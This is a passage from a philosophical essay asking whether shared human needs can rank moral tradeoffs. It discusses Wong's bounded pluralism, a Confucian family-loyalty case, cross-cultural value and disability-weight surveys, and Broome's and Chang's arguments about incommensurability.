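This seems to promise a tight constraint, since we can say in detail what makes an oak's roots good, but Cottingham doubts that we can do the same for people. Cows flourish when they have grass, space and fresh air. But a prisoner can still practise contemplation, which Aristotle thought was the highest activity, and some people believe that a starving man may reach nirvana. Cottingham concludes that human flourishing is an "indeterminate concept". He accepts that needs carry more moral force than wants but, like Barry, he asks what a need is *for*. The needs for survival are much the same for everyone but give us a very thin account of a good life, and we can't list the needs for fulfilment until we know what fulfilment is.

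The starving man is not a strong objection to premise (2). People who admire him for reaching nirvana don't recommend starvation for children, and they can agree that hunger seriously harms nearly everybody. Cottingham is more convincing about tradeoffs. He describes a scientist who gives up family, friends and fortune to work for years in a dingy laboratory. Whether people call this devotion or fanaticism depends on whether they think the research was worth it, and they may disagree about that even if they agree on every fact about the scientist's psychology.

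Foot could accept much of this. She held that being unable to have children is a defect in a human being, but that choosing not to have them need not be, because the human good differs from the good of a plant or an animal. She is surely right about childlessness, and her view also means that we can't find out how much family life is worth by studying what our bodies evolved to do.

Ney presents a dilemma for views like Foot's. If their idea of a natural function comes from scientific biology, they may exempt some ways of being human from moral criticism. For example, if natural selection had favoured men who were cruel to outsiders, it would be absurd to conclude that a gentle man is defective. A different idea of function, such as Foot's, makes this result easier to avoid, but such views then no longer show how ethics fits into the world that science describes.

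Ney tries to solve this problem by defining a trait's function as its contribution to the organism's survival, provided that another part of the organism regulates the trait because of that contribution. Moral thinking helps regulate our character, so it helps determine what our traits are for. Biological facts therefore can't override moral judgment in the way they seemed to in the case of the gentle man. But Ney also thinks that many human traits contribute to survival in incommensurable ways, and that moral thinking has to start from the judgments of a particular community. He expects some convergence on the broad outlines of justice, but leaves open whether people would converge on a substantial account of the good life. So even a version of Foot's approach that is tied more closely to science doesn't guarantee a complete ranking of tradeoffs.

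### What morality is for

In an interview with Marshall in *the pluralist*, Wong says the purposes of morality are to help people cooperate without relying on force and to help each person put conflicting motives in some order. He compares morality to a bridge. People invented bridges and can build them in many ways, but a bridge has to get them across the water, and the available materials limit the design. Morality's materials are human beings, who have both selfish and unselfish motives.

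For example, Wong thinks every adequate morality needs a norm of reciprocity, which requires people to return good for good. Suppose I spend two days helping a neighbour with the harvest, which saves the neighbour five days of work. If I get nothing back, I have lost two days, and I may not help next year. Some people would help anyway, but Wong thinks self-interest is too deep and persistent for a whole society to depend on them. If the neighbour gives me grain worth three days' work, I gain one day and the neighbour gains two.

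We would both gain from any return worth more than two days and less than five. Self-interest therefore explains why I must get something back, but not how much. The norm rules out a morality in which people take help and owe nothing, but it leaves open what counts as a fitting return.

Wong adds that people who ask others to accept a subordinate position must not justify it with falsehoods, such as the claim that women are naturally incapable of certain work. He calls this *justifiability to the governed*. Every adequate morality must also value *accommodation*, a willingness to stay on constructive terms with people who seriously disagree with us, because cooperation would be impossible if it always required agreement.

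Wong also argues that morality must support close relationships such as those in families, according to a review of his book *Natural Moralities* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. People need to be able to set priorities among their aims and act on them, and they develop this ability largely through their early caregivers. So a morality that required everyone to treat their own children exactly like strangers would probably undermine itself.

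Two earlier writers set looser limits. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that any society whose members want to survive needs what he called the *minimum content of natural law*. People are vulnerable, roughly equal in strength, only somewhat altruistic, short of resources, and limited in understanding and willpower. They therefore need rules against violence, some form of property, and a way to make promises binding. If we had unbreakable shells, we might not need the rule against killing. Hart's list is hard to reject because it depends on very little besides a wish to survive. But it doesn't settle whether property should be private or shared, and a society can have all these rules and still treat some of its members terribly.

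Berlin's "human horizon" depends on what we can understand as a human aim. He said he would not know what a man meant if the man worshipped trees only because they were made of wood and could give no further reason. We can understand both a warrior who lives for honour and a monk who lives for prayer, even if we share neither aim. The test therefore excludes very strange values, but it can't rank the rest.

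Wong sets tighter limits on which moralities are sound than Hart or Berlin does, but not all of his limits come from biology. A society can use false beliefs about race to get a great deal of cooperation from the people it oppresses. Wong excludes such a society's morality because he thinks morality developed as a largely voluntary form of cooperation, which people can accept without force or deception. This view is attractive, but someone could know everything about human needs and still reject it.

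The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions whether even reciprocity is universal. Mahayana Buddhists believe that everyone can become a Bodhisattva, someone who seeks enlightenment for the sake of all beings and has completely overcome self-interest. If they are right, self-interest isn't a permanent limit on morality. Wong could reply that even if everyone has this capacity, very few people have developed it, and a morality has to work for the rest of us too. That seems a good reason for most societies to have a norm of reciprocity, but it doesn't show that every possible human morality must include one.

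### Moralities that pass

Wong thinks that several moralities meet all these requirements. He mainly compares traditions that put relationships and community first, such as Confucianism, with those that put individual rights and autonomy first. He warns against exaggerating the contrast, because Confucians also care about protecting individuals, though they try to reconcile each person's interests with those of others, and defenders of rights need enough community to make people care about rights besides their own. Wong has concluded that neither the best versions of Confucianism nor the best versions of some Western moralities are in error.

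Wong rejects both the claim that there is a single true morality and the claim that every morality is as good as any other. In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism* (2023), he describes the sound moralities as a "bounded plurality" and considers what follows for disputes about abortion and female genital cutting.

Part of Wong's evidence is an experience he calls *moral ambivalence*. You disagree with someone about a moral question, see that they are being reasonable, and become less sure that your own answer is the only right one. Wong thinks this usually happens because you both accept the same values but give them different priorities. According to the review, the experience is probably not common, since many people can call an opponent reasonable without losing any confidence in their own view. People who do feel ambivalent may feel that way only because they already believe there are several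 sound moralities.

Wong has a better argument that doesn't depend on how people feel. If human nature rules out many moralities but doesn't narrow them down to one, we shouldn't be surprised to find several that work. According to the review, this argument is central to his case, and he defends it powerfully. But even if several moralities work equally well, it doesn't follow that several are true. To reach that conclusion, Wong holds that the norms a group accepts determine what makes its members' moral statements true, as long as those norms respect the universal limits. He thinks the group has to set most of these priorities because cooperation would break down if each person set their own.

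### One partial ranking or several complete ones

Someone could accept every limit that Wong finds in human nature and still believe in a single morality with one true, partial ranking of worlds. That ranking would put plenty above famine but leave many tradeoffs unranked. Another view is that there are several complete rankings, each true for its own community. The two views can agree on every comparison that all the communities share, so they are easy to confuse.

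A story in the *Analects*, a collection of Confucius's sayings, shows how moralities differ. A governor boasts that a man in his country was so upright that he testified against his father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that in his country fathers cover up for their sons, and sons for their fathers, and that uprightness lies in doing so.

For a modern version, suppose a woman discovers that her father has stolen a neighbour's savings. There are four ways things could turn out:

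- *Return*: her father gives the money back, and the family stays together.
- *Testimony*: she testifies, the neighbour gets the money back, and the family breaks up.
- *Silence*: she says nothing, the neighbour never gets the money back, and the family stays together.
- *Ruin*: she testifies after her father has spent the money, so the neighbour gets nothing and the family breaks up.

If only the family and the neighbour's right to the money matter, dominance ranks five of the six pairs. Return is the best option and Ruin is the worst. Only the choice between Testimony and Silence involves a tradeoff. One community might give priority to relationships and rank Silence higher, while another might give priority to rights and rank Testimony higher.

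| Claim | One partial ranking | Several complete rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Return is better than Testimony | True | True in both communities |
| Silence is better than Testimony | False | True only in the relationship-centred community |
| Testimony is better than Silence | False | True only in the rights-centred community |
| Either one is better or they are equally good | False | True in both communities |

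The view that there is one ranking with a gap in it implies that both communities are wrong, though it may seem more respectful of them. One believes that Silence is better and the other that Testimony is better, but if the worlds are unranked, neither belief is true. On Gert's view, neither community has to be mistaken. If there are several complete rankings, each community is right about its own question, though it is then less clear what they disagree about when they argue.

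The views also differ about what the daughter should think of her choice. Suppose she lives in the rights-centred community and stays silent. She has chosen the worse world if her community's complete ranking is true for her, but not if there is one partial ranking. On the partial view, her neighbours may still have a good reason to blame her, perhaps because everybody there has promised to cooperate with the courts, but the reason can't be that Silence is worse than Testimony.

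Evolution doesn't settle the disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that our sense of special duties to family may come partly from an evolved tendency to favour relatives. That could explain why the daughter finds it so hard to testify. But people in the rights-centred community have inherited the same tendency, and some of them testify anyway. Explaining why she loves her father also doesn't establish how much his freedom is worth compared with the neighbour's savings.

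Wong's argument about cooperation doesn't clearly support several complete rankings either. A country has to choose which side of the road people drive on, because letting each driver decide would cause chaos. Once it has chosen the left, people there ought to drive on the left, but that doesn't make a world where everyone drives on the left better than one where everyone drives on the right. Similarly, a community may need a rule on whether people must testify against relatives, and its members may have a duty to follow the rule it chooses, even if neither option leads to a better world than the other. So a person who believes in one partial ranking can explain why local customs matter.

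Belonging to more than one community causes a further problem. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a hypothetical case in which a few Confucian families live in a largely individualistic society like the United States. If the daughter comes from one of these families, Silence is better by her family's tradition and Testimony is better by her country's. The reviewer thinks Wong needs to explain which norms make her judgment true. Combining the two rankings requires deciding how much weight each should get. If she can pick for herself, we are close to saying that each person has their own moral truth, which Wong wants to avoid. A single partial ranking avoids this problem because it gives everyone the same answer, even when the answer is that neither world is better.

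A community's ranking is also unlikely to be complete. Wong says that even people within one tradition disagree in ways that no facts would settle. The relationship-centred community might agree that a son should stay silent about a stolen sheep and that he should testify if his father is poisoning the village well, but not agree about the neighbour's savings. Wong's theory would then give us several *partial* rankings, each going further than what all communities share. This is more realistic than several complete rankings, and gives even less support to the conclusion that our needs settle every tradeoff.

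People seeking common ground sometimes look for an overlapping consensus, Rawls's term for principles that people with different moral outlooks can all accept for their own reasons. In a 2025 article listed on Duke University's publications page *David B. Wong*, Wong argues that this approach has significant limitations when it comes to concrete norms. The daughter's case illustrates one of them. Both communities accept that family loyalty matters and that people have a right to their savings. They would all be glad if her father returned the money, but their agreement doesn't help her if he refuses.

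### The universalist reply

Universalists, who believe in a single true morality, can reply that apparent moral differences arise because people get the facts wrong or believe whatever suits their interests. If the relationship-centred community consisted mainly of fathers who wanted their own wrongdoing concealed, we would have good reason to distrust its ranking. Wong agrees that both kinds of mistake are common, but doesn't think they explain every difference. He told Marshall that universalists usually dismiss other traditions in an "abstract and hand-wavy" way, without seriously trying to understand how people in those traditions defend their views.

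That is a fair complaint about many philosophers, but it doesn't show that no hidden mistake exists. Slaveholding societies contained thoughtful people who could defend slavery at length. When Wong finds no error in the best versions of two traditions, a universalist can tell him to keep looking. Wong admits that he isn't sure his analysis has gone deep enough. But he can reply that the same doubt applies to the universalist's own tradition, and gives nobody a reason to think that theirs is the one without the mistake.

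Universalists can also explain the communities' different judgments by their different circumstances. Suppose the relationship-centred community has corrupt courts and no pensions. If the father goes to prison, his wife may starve, and the judge may keep the neighbour's money. In the other community, the courts are honest and the state would support his wife. A single principle, such as "do whatever protects people's basic needs best", could favour silence in the first community and testimony in the second. The communities would then be ranking different worlds, so their rankings would not conflict.

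This reply probably explains much moral variety. We can test it by asking people in both communities about the same circumstances, including how honest the judge is and how large the widow's pension is. If they then agree, their moralities only appeared to differ. If they still disagree, as Wong expects them to in some cases, the universalist has to find another explanation. Wong attributes the remaining differences to *local criteria*, his term for the priorities among values that distinguish one morality from another and that human nature doesn't determine.

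A universalist could also say that the true morality permits both choices. The daughter may testify or stay silent, and people in either community would be wrong to condemn her. This fits the cases Wong describes without requiring a separate moral truth for each community. But a universalist who explains the permission by saying that neither Silence nor Testimony is better, and that they aren't equally good, has accepted that the one true ranking is partial. To defend a complete ranking, the universalist would have to say how much of the neighbour's money it takes to outweigh the break-up of a family, and why people who understand both losses should accept that figure.

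## What cross-cultural studies find about needs and tradeoffs

Surveys can show whether people with the same needs give similar answers when asked how much of a neighbour's money would outweigh the break-up of a family, but they can't establish which answer is right. Researchers have found strong agreement between countries about which things are good and which are bad. They have less often studied how people weigh these things against each other, and the evidence for agreement on that is much weaker.

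### One design with different settings

Evolutionary theory gives some reason to expect this pattern. In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue that anything as complex as an eye, or a mental mechanism for dealing with threats, depends on many genes that have to work together. Each child gets a random mixture of its parents' genes. As a simplified example, suppose an organ needs ten genes, each gene comes in two equally common versions, and the organ works only if all ten versions match. A child who got each version at random would have a 1 in 512 chance of a working organ. So the genes for complex organs have to be nearly the same in everybody.

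The argument allows for differences of degree. Almost everyone's stomach has the same basic structure, but no two are exactly the same size or shape. Tooby and Cosmides imagine that everyone has the same mechanism for regulating aggression, but that inherited differences give some people a "shorter fuse". They also report that about 85% of human genetic variation is within groups such as nations and tribes. If people inherit different exchange rates, we should expect many of the differences to be between neighbours.

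An exchange rate is a quantity, like the size of a stomach. The argument gives us reason to think that Ann and Ben have the same basic concerns, but not that they weigh safety against freedom in the same way. A defender of common rates could reply that selection also reduces variation in quantities. According to Tooby and Cosmides, the longer and more intensely selection acts on a trait, the less inherited variation remains. Perhaps people differ less over how much danger to accept for food, which our ancestors had to decide constantly, than over how much privacy to give up for fewer burglaries.

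But people who inherited the same mechanism could still have different rates, because its output can depend on their circumstances. Suppose everyone values a point of safety at one point of freedom, plus a tenth of a point for each violent crime they saw as a child. If Ann saw ten and Ben saw none, Ann's rate is 2 and Ben's is 1. Their shared nature doesn't determine which rate is right.

### What people value everywhere

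In *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World*, Tay and Diener (2011) used Gallup surveys from 123 countries to compare how well people's needs were met with how they rated their lives and how they felt. The needs were food and shelter, safety, social support, respect, mastery and autonomy. In every region of the world, people whose needs were met tended to report greater well-being, so these needs are unlikely to matter only in some cultures. The surveys can't show how much of the relationship is causal, because cheerful people may also find it easier to make friends.

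Any exchange rate we drew from data like these, such as counting enough food as worth twice as much as respect, would depend on which kind of well-being we measured. Tay and Diener found that people's overall evaluations of their lives were most closely associated with basic needs, while their positive feelings were most closely associated with social support and respect. So a government that wanted people to rate their lives highly would use a different rate from one that wanted them to enjoy their days.

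In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse argue that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation. They therefore predicted that every society would approve of seven things: helping relatives, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property. To test this, they searched anthropologists' writings on 60 societies around the world and found 962 cases in which a society treated one of these as morally good or bad.

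People considered cooperative behavior morally good in 961 of 962 ethnographic passages. The exception came from the Chuuk, a Pacific people who could admire someone for stealing openly because it showed that he wasn't afraid of others. In seven other passages, the Chuuk approved of respecting property.

The evidence is much better for some of the seven than for others. Curry and colleagues found approval of respecting property in 54 societies, but approval of dividing disputed resources in only nine. If one society in ten disapproved, a random sample of 54 would have about a 0.3% chance of including none of them, while a sample of nine would have a 39% chance. The coders also counted a mere mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" as approval. Individuals may also disagree with what their society generally approves of. In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul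 Bloom mentions communities of anarchists who would reject the ethics of deferring to superiors.

For tradeoffs, the more important limitation is that the passages rarely describe a conflict between two goods. The daughter whose father stole a neighbour's savings must choose between helping a relative and respecting property, and both are on the list. Curry and colleagues found 18 passages in which two of the seven conflicted, half of them about family and group, but they couldn't measure how societies resolved such conflicts. Their impression was that family came before the group in some societies and after it in others. In some places people had an overwhelming duty to take revenge, while in others they were supposed to forgo it for the sake of group solidarity. Curry and colleagues expected such differences because their theory predicts that societies will prioritize the kinds of cooperation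 that benefit them most.

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, came closer to measuring priorities by asking people how important values were as guiding principles in their lives. The scale ran from −1, for a value they opposed, to 7, for one of supreme importance. The main evidence came from representative or nearly representative samples in 13 countries. They also surveyed about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 countries and 19,000 students in 54, for a total of 63 countries.

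They sorted the values into ten types. In the 13 main samples, people on average put benevolence first, which includes honesty, loyalty and helpfulness. Self-direction and universalism, or concern for everyone's welfare, came next, followed by security and conformity. Power came last. The ratings in each country had an average correlation of 0.92 with the average ratings in the other twelve. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no such relationship.)

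Agreement was weaker in Africa, where the average correlation was 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students. On average, teachers and students in every black African sample ranked conformity first and gave unusually little importance to self-direction. Schwartz and Bardi thought that several samples, including those from Nigeria and Uganda, had given partly unreliable answers, so some of the difference may be due to error. But the same alternative order appeared in all the black African samples, which makes it less likely that error explains the whole difference.

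People rated self-direction slightly above security on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant in the 13 main samples. Even a large difference wouldn't settle whether Ben is right, because what someone would give up depends on how much of each good is at stake. A person can rate friendship above physical safety as a guiding principle and still cancel dinner with a friend to repair the brakes on the car.

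### High correlations with different rates

Ann and Ben disagree about their two countries, but their scores for countries in general would be highly correlated. Suppose many countries have random scores for safety and freedom, drawn independently from the same bell curve. Ann counts safety double, and Ben counts the two goods equally. The correlation between their totals is about 0.95, higher than the average that Schwartz and Bardi found between countries.

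Ann and Ben will rank about 90% of randomly chosen pairs of these countries the same way. But dominance settles half of all pairs, so all of their disagreements are in the other half, where they disagree about one pair in five. The correlation is so high partly because it includes the pairs that dominance settles.

Even a correlation of exactly 1 doesn't guarantee that people make the same tradeoffs. Suppose two countries give four illnesses these scores for how bad it is to live with them for a year, where 0 is full health and 1 is as bad as death:

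| Illness | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Moderate | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Severe | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Very severe | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Both countries rank the illnesses in the same order, and the correlation is perfect because each step up in the first country matches a step half as large in the second. Suppose a clinic can cure either one person with the very severe illness or two people with the mild one. In the first country, curing the very severe case prevents a loss of 0.4 and curing the two mild cases prevents a loss of 0.2, so the clinic should treat the very severe case. In the second, the losses are 0.4 and 0.5, so it should treat the two mild cases.

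Another problem is that researchers usually correlate averages, which hide differences between individuals. If the ratings of two people chosen at random from anywhere in the world had an average correlation of only 0.1, the average ratings of 200 people in one place and 200 in another would still have a correlation of about 0.96, because individual differences mostly cancel out. Most of Schwartz and Bardi's samples contained between 180 and 300 people. Their result shows that countries have similar averages, but two people in the same country may still have very different priorities.

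Two groups' averages can also be highly correlated and still differ in important ways. Schwartz and Bardi found a correlation of 0.93 between the averages for teachers and students, but the groups differed significantly on eight of the ten types of value. Teachers cared more about security, tradition and conformity, and students cared more about self-direction, stimulation and pleasure. Both groups agree that benevolence matters a great deal and power matters little, but a school run by its students would probably have different rules from one run by its teachers.

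### How bad different illnesses are

The Global Burden of Disease study, which measures the harm that diseases and injuries do around the world, needs numbers for how bad each condition is compared with others. It gives each condition a *disability weight* between 0 (full health) and 1 (death), so ten years with a condition weighted 0.1 count as the loss of one year of life. According to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*, a panel of ten health experts produced the first large set of weights in the 1990s. After critics objected to relying on so few people, the project turned to the public, and more than 60,000 people have now contributed.

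For the Global Burden of Disease 2010 disability weights, researchers surveyed households in five countries and ran an online survey with respondents from 167 countries. Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012), in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, reported "highly consistent results" across cultures. They concluded that people broadly share values about losses of health, and that worries about cultural variation may be exaggerated. Nord (2013), in *Disability weights in the Global Burden of Disease 2010*, objected that the meaning of the weights is unclear and that the study overstates international agreement.

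People in these surveys read short descriptions of two imaginary people, for example one with frequent diarrhoea and one with a low fever, and said who was healthier. The healthier person may not have the better life. A fit prisoner is healthier than a free woman with asthma, but most people would rather be the woman. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* (Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues, 2015) acknowledges that the disability weights calculated from such answers are supposed to measure lost health, not lost welfare. So even if everyone agreed on the weights, we still wouldn't know how to trade health for freedom or company.

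Respondents in these comparisons only had to say which person was healthier, so researchers infer the size of the difference from the share who chose each answer. If 95% think the person with the fever is healthier, the statistical model treats the difference as large, and if 55% do, as small. This works reasonably well if people make more mistakes when two conditions are nearly equal. But a tiny difference that everyone can recognise may look bigger than a large difference that people dispute.

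Salomon (2015) describes a later round that added online surveys from Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. Maertens de Noordhout, Devleesschauwer and colleagues (2017), in *Disability weights for infectious diseases in four European countries*, compared the 30,660 respondents' answers across the four countries for 74 infection-related conditions. The correlations between countries in the strength of people's judgments ranged from 0.89 (Hungary and the Netherlands) to 0.95 (Hungary and Italy), though the paper's abstract gives 0.97 to 0.99. After the researchers converted the judgments into weights, the correlations were at least 0.99.

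Some of the weights still differed widely between countries. Severe physical and mental impairment had a weight of 0.496 in Hungary and a fairly close 0.432 in Sweden, but 0.200 in the Netherlands. Hungary and Sweden differed more on a stoma, a surgical opening that lets waste leave the body into a bag, which had a weight of 0.301 in Hungary and 0.051 in Sweden.

Suppose a hospital can prevent either one case of severe impairment or five stomas, each lasting a year. Hungary's weights put the five stomas at about 1.5 in total, three times as bad as the impairment. Sweden's weights put them at about 0.26 in total, less bad than the impairment. The two countries' weights have a correlation of at least 0.99, yet they would lead the hospital to opposite choices.

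We shouldn't rely too much on this example. With 74 conditions and six pairs of countries, some large differences will probably occur by chance, and the estimates are imprecise. For example, Hungary's weight for being in intensive care was 0.597, with an uncertainty interval from 0.464 to 0.690. Translators may also have chosen words that made a condition sound worse in one language than in another. Still, a statistical model that allowed the countries to differ fitted the answers better than one that didn't, and better than models based on age, sex, education or experience of illness.

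The agreement also calls for some caution, because Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues used the weights from the 2010 global study to put people's judgments on the scale from 0 to 1. Their survey included questions that compared illness directly with death, but they didn't use the answers for the European weights. The results from the four countries therefore don't independently confirm how many years of illness are as bad as losing a year of life.

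*Establishing disability weights for congenital pediatric surgical conditions* shows how much the method of converting comparisons into weights can matter. The researchers asked 78 people in Kenya, most of them health professionals, to compare the health of children born with different conditions, including a bowel disorder called Hirschsprung's disease. The disease after a colostomy (a kind of stoma) had a weight of 0.351 when the researchers converted the comparisons using the same people's answers about giving up years of life, and 0.170 when they converted the same comparisons using the global weights. Ten years with the condition are as bad as losing three and a half years of life on the first scale, and less than two on the second.

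Hearing loss raises similar doubts. *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea* gives complete hearing loss a weight of 0.669, about twenty times the 2010 global weight of 0.033. The study also reports that the global weight rose to 0.215 in the 2013 revision, more than six times the 2010 figure. Because two rounds of the same project differed by that much, we can't attribute the whole gap between the Korean and global weights to Korean values.

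More recent surveys still find high correlations and some differences in the weights. *Disability weights for environmental noise-related health states* covers 82 conditions in four European countries. Its weights correlate highly with earlier ones but are slightly lower than those from 2010, even though the descriptions and method were the same. Haagsma and Charalampous (2024), in *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, surveyed 3,994 people to produce national weights. He, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Can global or national disability weights represent provincial level?*, sought weights for the Chinese province of Anhui and say that whether one universal set is desirable is still debated.

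### Years of life and whose life to save

Health economists also ask people directly what they would give up. In a *time trade-off*, you choose between ten years with a condition and fewer years in full health. If you think ten years with the condition are as good as eight healthy ones, each year with it is worth 0.8 of a healthy year. Because people are judging which life is better for them, their answers are much closer to an exchange rate than judgments about who is healthier.

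Many countries have used this method to value the health states described by the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the worst state, a person can't walk, wash or dress, or do any usual activities, and is in extreme pain and extremely anxious or depressed. The value of this state is −0.025 in the Japanese set (Shiroiwa and colleagues 2016, *Comparison of Value Set Based on DCE and/or TTO Data*) and −0.865 in *The Indonesian EQ-5D-5L Value Set* (Purba and colleagues 2017). Negative values mean that people consider the state worse than being dead.

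By the Japanese figure, ten years in this state cancel out the good of three months in full health, compared with more than eight and a half years by the Indonesian figure. People in both countries think the state is terrible, and no plausible theory of human needs would deny it. Yet they differ enormously over how much healthy life they would give up to avoid it. Some of the difference may come from how interviewers explained the task, or from reluctance to call any life worse than death. But if that reluctance comes from a belief about the value of life, it is part of the disagreement and we shouldn't correct for it.

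In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) asked visitors to a website whom a self-driving car should spare when it could not avoid killing somebody. They collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Around the world, people tended to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

The strength of these preferences varied. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Taiwan than in a group that included many Latin American countries. Two people can agree that it is better to save more lives and to save younger people, but disagree about whether to save one child or two old people.

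Visitors chose to take part, and many were young men, so the results don't represent whole countries. Visitors also judged what a car should do, which may differ from judging which outcome is better. Someone might think a child's death would be the greater loss, but refuse to let a machine choose victims by age. Their answer would look like a weak preference for young lives when it was an objection to age discrimination.

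### Why people give different answers

Observed differences in exchange rates don't prove that there is no correct rate. Swedes may give a stoma a low weight because they expect good surgery and a reliable supply of bags, while Hungarians imagine something harder to live with. Researchers could test this by describing the medical care, the cost and other people's reactions in much more detail. Descriptions in the European surveys were at most 35 words long, so respondents had to imagine many of the details.

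People may also be mistaken about what an illness is like. In the European surveys, people with a disease or injury gave much the same answers as everyone else (a correlation of 0.99), which suggests that being ill in general doesn't change people's judgments much. But somebody with back pain may know no more than a healthy person about living with a stoma, so to find out whether people are mistaken about a condition, we would need to ask those who have it.

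Differences within countries make it harder to attribute all disagreement to national culture. In Italy, the correlation between people with low and high incomes was 0.89, the same as between Hungary and the Netherlands. Chance probably lowered the Italian figure, since only 472 of the Italians had high incomes. If the difference is real, a single Italian exchange rate combines the views of people who disagree, and a government that adopts it favours some of them over others.

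A forced choice can hide a different kind of uncertainty. Suppose half the people in a survey say that a person with a stoma is healthier, and half say that a person with chronic pain is. They may all think the two are equally healthy and pick one at random. They may be split between two firm, opposite views. Or they may all find the conditions impossible to compare, and pick one only because they have to answer. The statistical model gives the two conditions equal weight in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, researchers would have to let people say that they can't rank the conditions, and then ask what they would say if one were slightly milder.

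## What unranked cases are, and how to choose between them

Of Ann and Ben's two countries, the one with the powerful police scores 8 for safety and 4 for freedom, and the one with warrants scores 6 and 7. Suppose shared needs establish only that a point of safety is worth between one and two points of freedom. The countries tie at a rate of 1.5. The one with the powerful police ranks higher above that rate and the one with warrants ranks higher below it, so shared needs leave them unranked.

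Philosophers disagree about what this means. There may be an exact rate that nobody knows, or the word "better" may be too vague to settle the case. It may also be that neither country is better and they aren't equally good either, or that people may reasonably prefer whichever they like.

### The small-improvement argument

The usual way to tell a tie from an unranked pair is to improve one option slightly. Suppose a new law makes the powerful police leave a receipt for anything they take, which raises that country's freedom from 4 to 4.1. We can then argue as follows:

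1. Neither of the original countries is better than the other.
2. The police country with receipts is better than the police country without them.
3. The police country with receipts isn't better than the country with warrants.
4. So the original countries aren't equally good.

Andersson and Herlitz (2022), in *Value Incommensurability*, call this the most influential argument that some options are neither better, worse nor equally good. Besides its premises, the argument relies only on the principle that if two things are equally good, anything better than one is also better than the other.

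Anybody who thinks there is one correct exchange rate has to reject a premise, but which one depends on the rate.

| Correct rate | Original countries | Police with receipts, or warrants | Premise that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | Warrants better | Warrants better | 1 |
| 1.47 | Warrants better | Police with receipts better | 1 and 3 |
| 1.50 | Tie | Police with receipts better | 3 |
| 1.60 | Police better | Police with receipts better | 1 and 3 |

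Someone who thinks these cases seem unranked only because of our ignorance will say that one row is right and we can't tell which. This would explain why premises 1 and 3 seem true. For example, a historian may not know which of two ancient armies was larger, and learning that one had ten more men than she thought probably wouldn't help her decide.

But the historian knows what would settle the question, such as a reliable list of the soldiers. Andersson and Herlitz doubt that all hard comparisons are like this, because studying the options further or asking experts often doesn't seem to help. Ann and Ben already agree on every fact about the two countries. The only thing they could be ignorant of is the rate itself, and a defender of shared needs would have to explain what about human beings makes the rate 1.47 and not 1.6. The rate might be a fact nobody could ever discover, but then we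 need some other reason to believe it exists.

### Whether "better" is vague

In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome (2022) thinks hard comparisons are like asking whether a man with thinning hair is bald. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest. We could draw the line in many places without misusing the word, and philosophers call each possible line a *sharpening*. On the theory Broome uses, a statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening.

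Suppose each rate from 1 to 2 is a sharpening of "better". Premise 1 is then true only at a rate of 1.5, where premise 3 is false. So no sharpening makes all the premises true, and the argument fails. The vagueness theorist can accept that neither country is *definitely* better, which may be all we meant by premise 1. But that doesn't imply that they aren't equally good.

On this view, it is also definitely true that either one country is better or they are equally good, because this holds at every rate. A vagueness theorist can accept the conclusion of the argument from shared needs, that there is a complete ranking. But no particular ranking is definitely the right one, so the conclusion does not help a government decide which country to choose.

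Broome contrasts vagueness with *hard incommensurateness*, where it is definitely true that neither option is better and that they aren't equally good. We can see the difference by keeping the country with warrants as it is and varying the freedom of the country with the powerful police. Below 3 points, the country with warrants is better at every rate in the range, and above 5, the police country is. Broome asks whether the cases in between are all borderline or whether there is a region in the middle where definitely neither country is better.

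Broome once argued against such a region with what he called the *collapsing principle*. Suppose the region exists but has a blurred upper edge, at around 5 points. A police country at that edge is definitely not worse than the country with warrants, and may be better. Broome thought this was enough to make it definitely better. If so, it isn't a borderline case, and the region can't have a blurred edge.

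The philosopher Luke Elson has since convinced Broome that the collapsing principle has exceptions. Elson imagines that all he wants from a holiday is a large country. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not better than France, but France may be better than Ireland. By the collapsing principle, France is definitely better, which could be true only if France is definitely large. The same reasoning about France and China implies that France is definitely not large. Broome replies that the example is contrived and that the principle may well hold in ordinary cases, but he no longer treats it as a proof.

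His other argument is about degrees. If the police country's freedom rises from 3.5 to 4.5 points, its claim to be the better country seems to get stronger. Vagueness explains this easily, because the police country is better at rates above 1.75 when it has 3.5 points, and at rates above 1.25 when it has 4.5. In a region of hard incommensurateness, it would be simply "not better" throughout. This is an advantage of vagueness, but other views can share it. Someone who thinks that reasonable people can hold any rate from 1 to 2 could say that more of them would favour the police country at 4.5.

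In Andersson and Herlitz's collection, Ruth Chang objects that vagueness is the wrong model, because we can resolve vagueness by stipulation. If we decide that a man with thinning hair counts as bald, no question remains about whether he is. But if a parliament decided that "better" implies a rate of 1.6, so that the police country comes out ahead, Ben could still ask whether it really is better. Chang calls this remaining question *resolutional remainder*. She denies that it is just anxiety about important decisions, since a teacher who arbitrarily declares one child's finger painting more beautiful than another's leaves it just as open whether it really is.

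Chang's objection seems right about Ann and Ben, who aren't arguing about how to use a word. A vagueness theorist might answer that moral questions always stay open in this way. But if stipulating a meaning for "better" would settle nothing, it is unclear how much the word's vagueness explains.

### Incommensurable, or on a par

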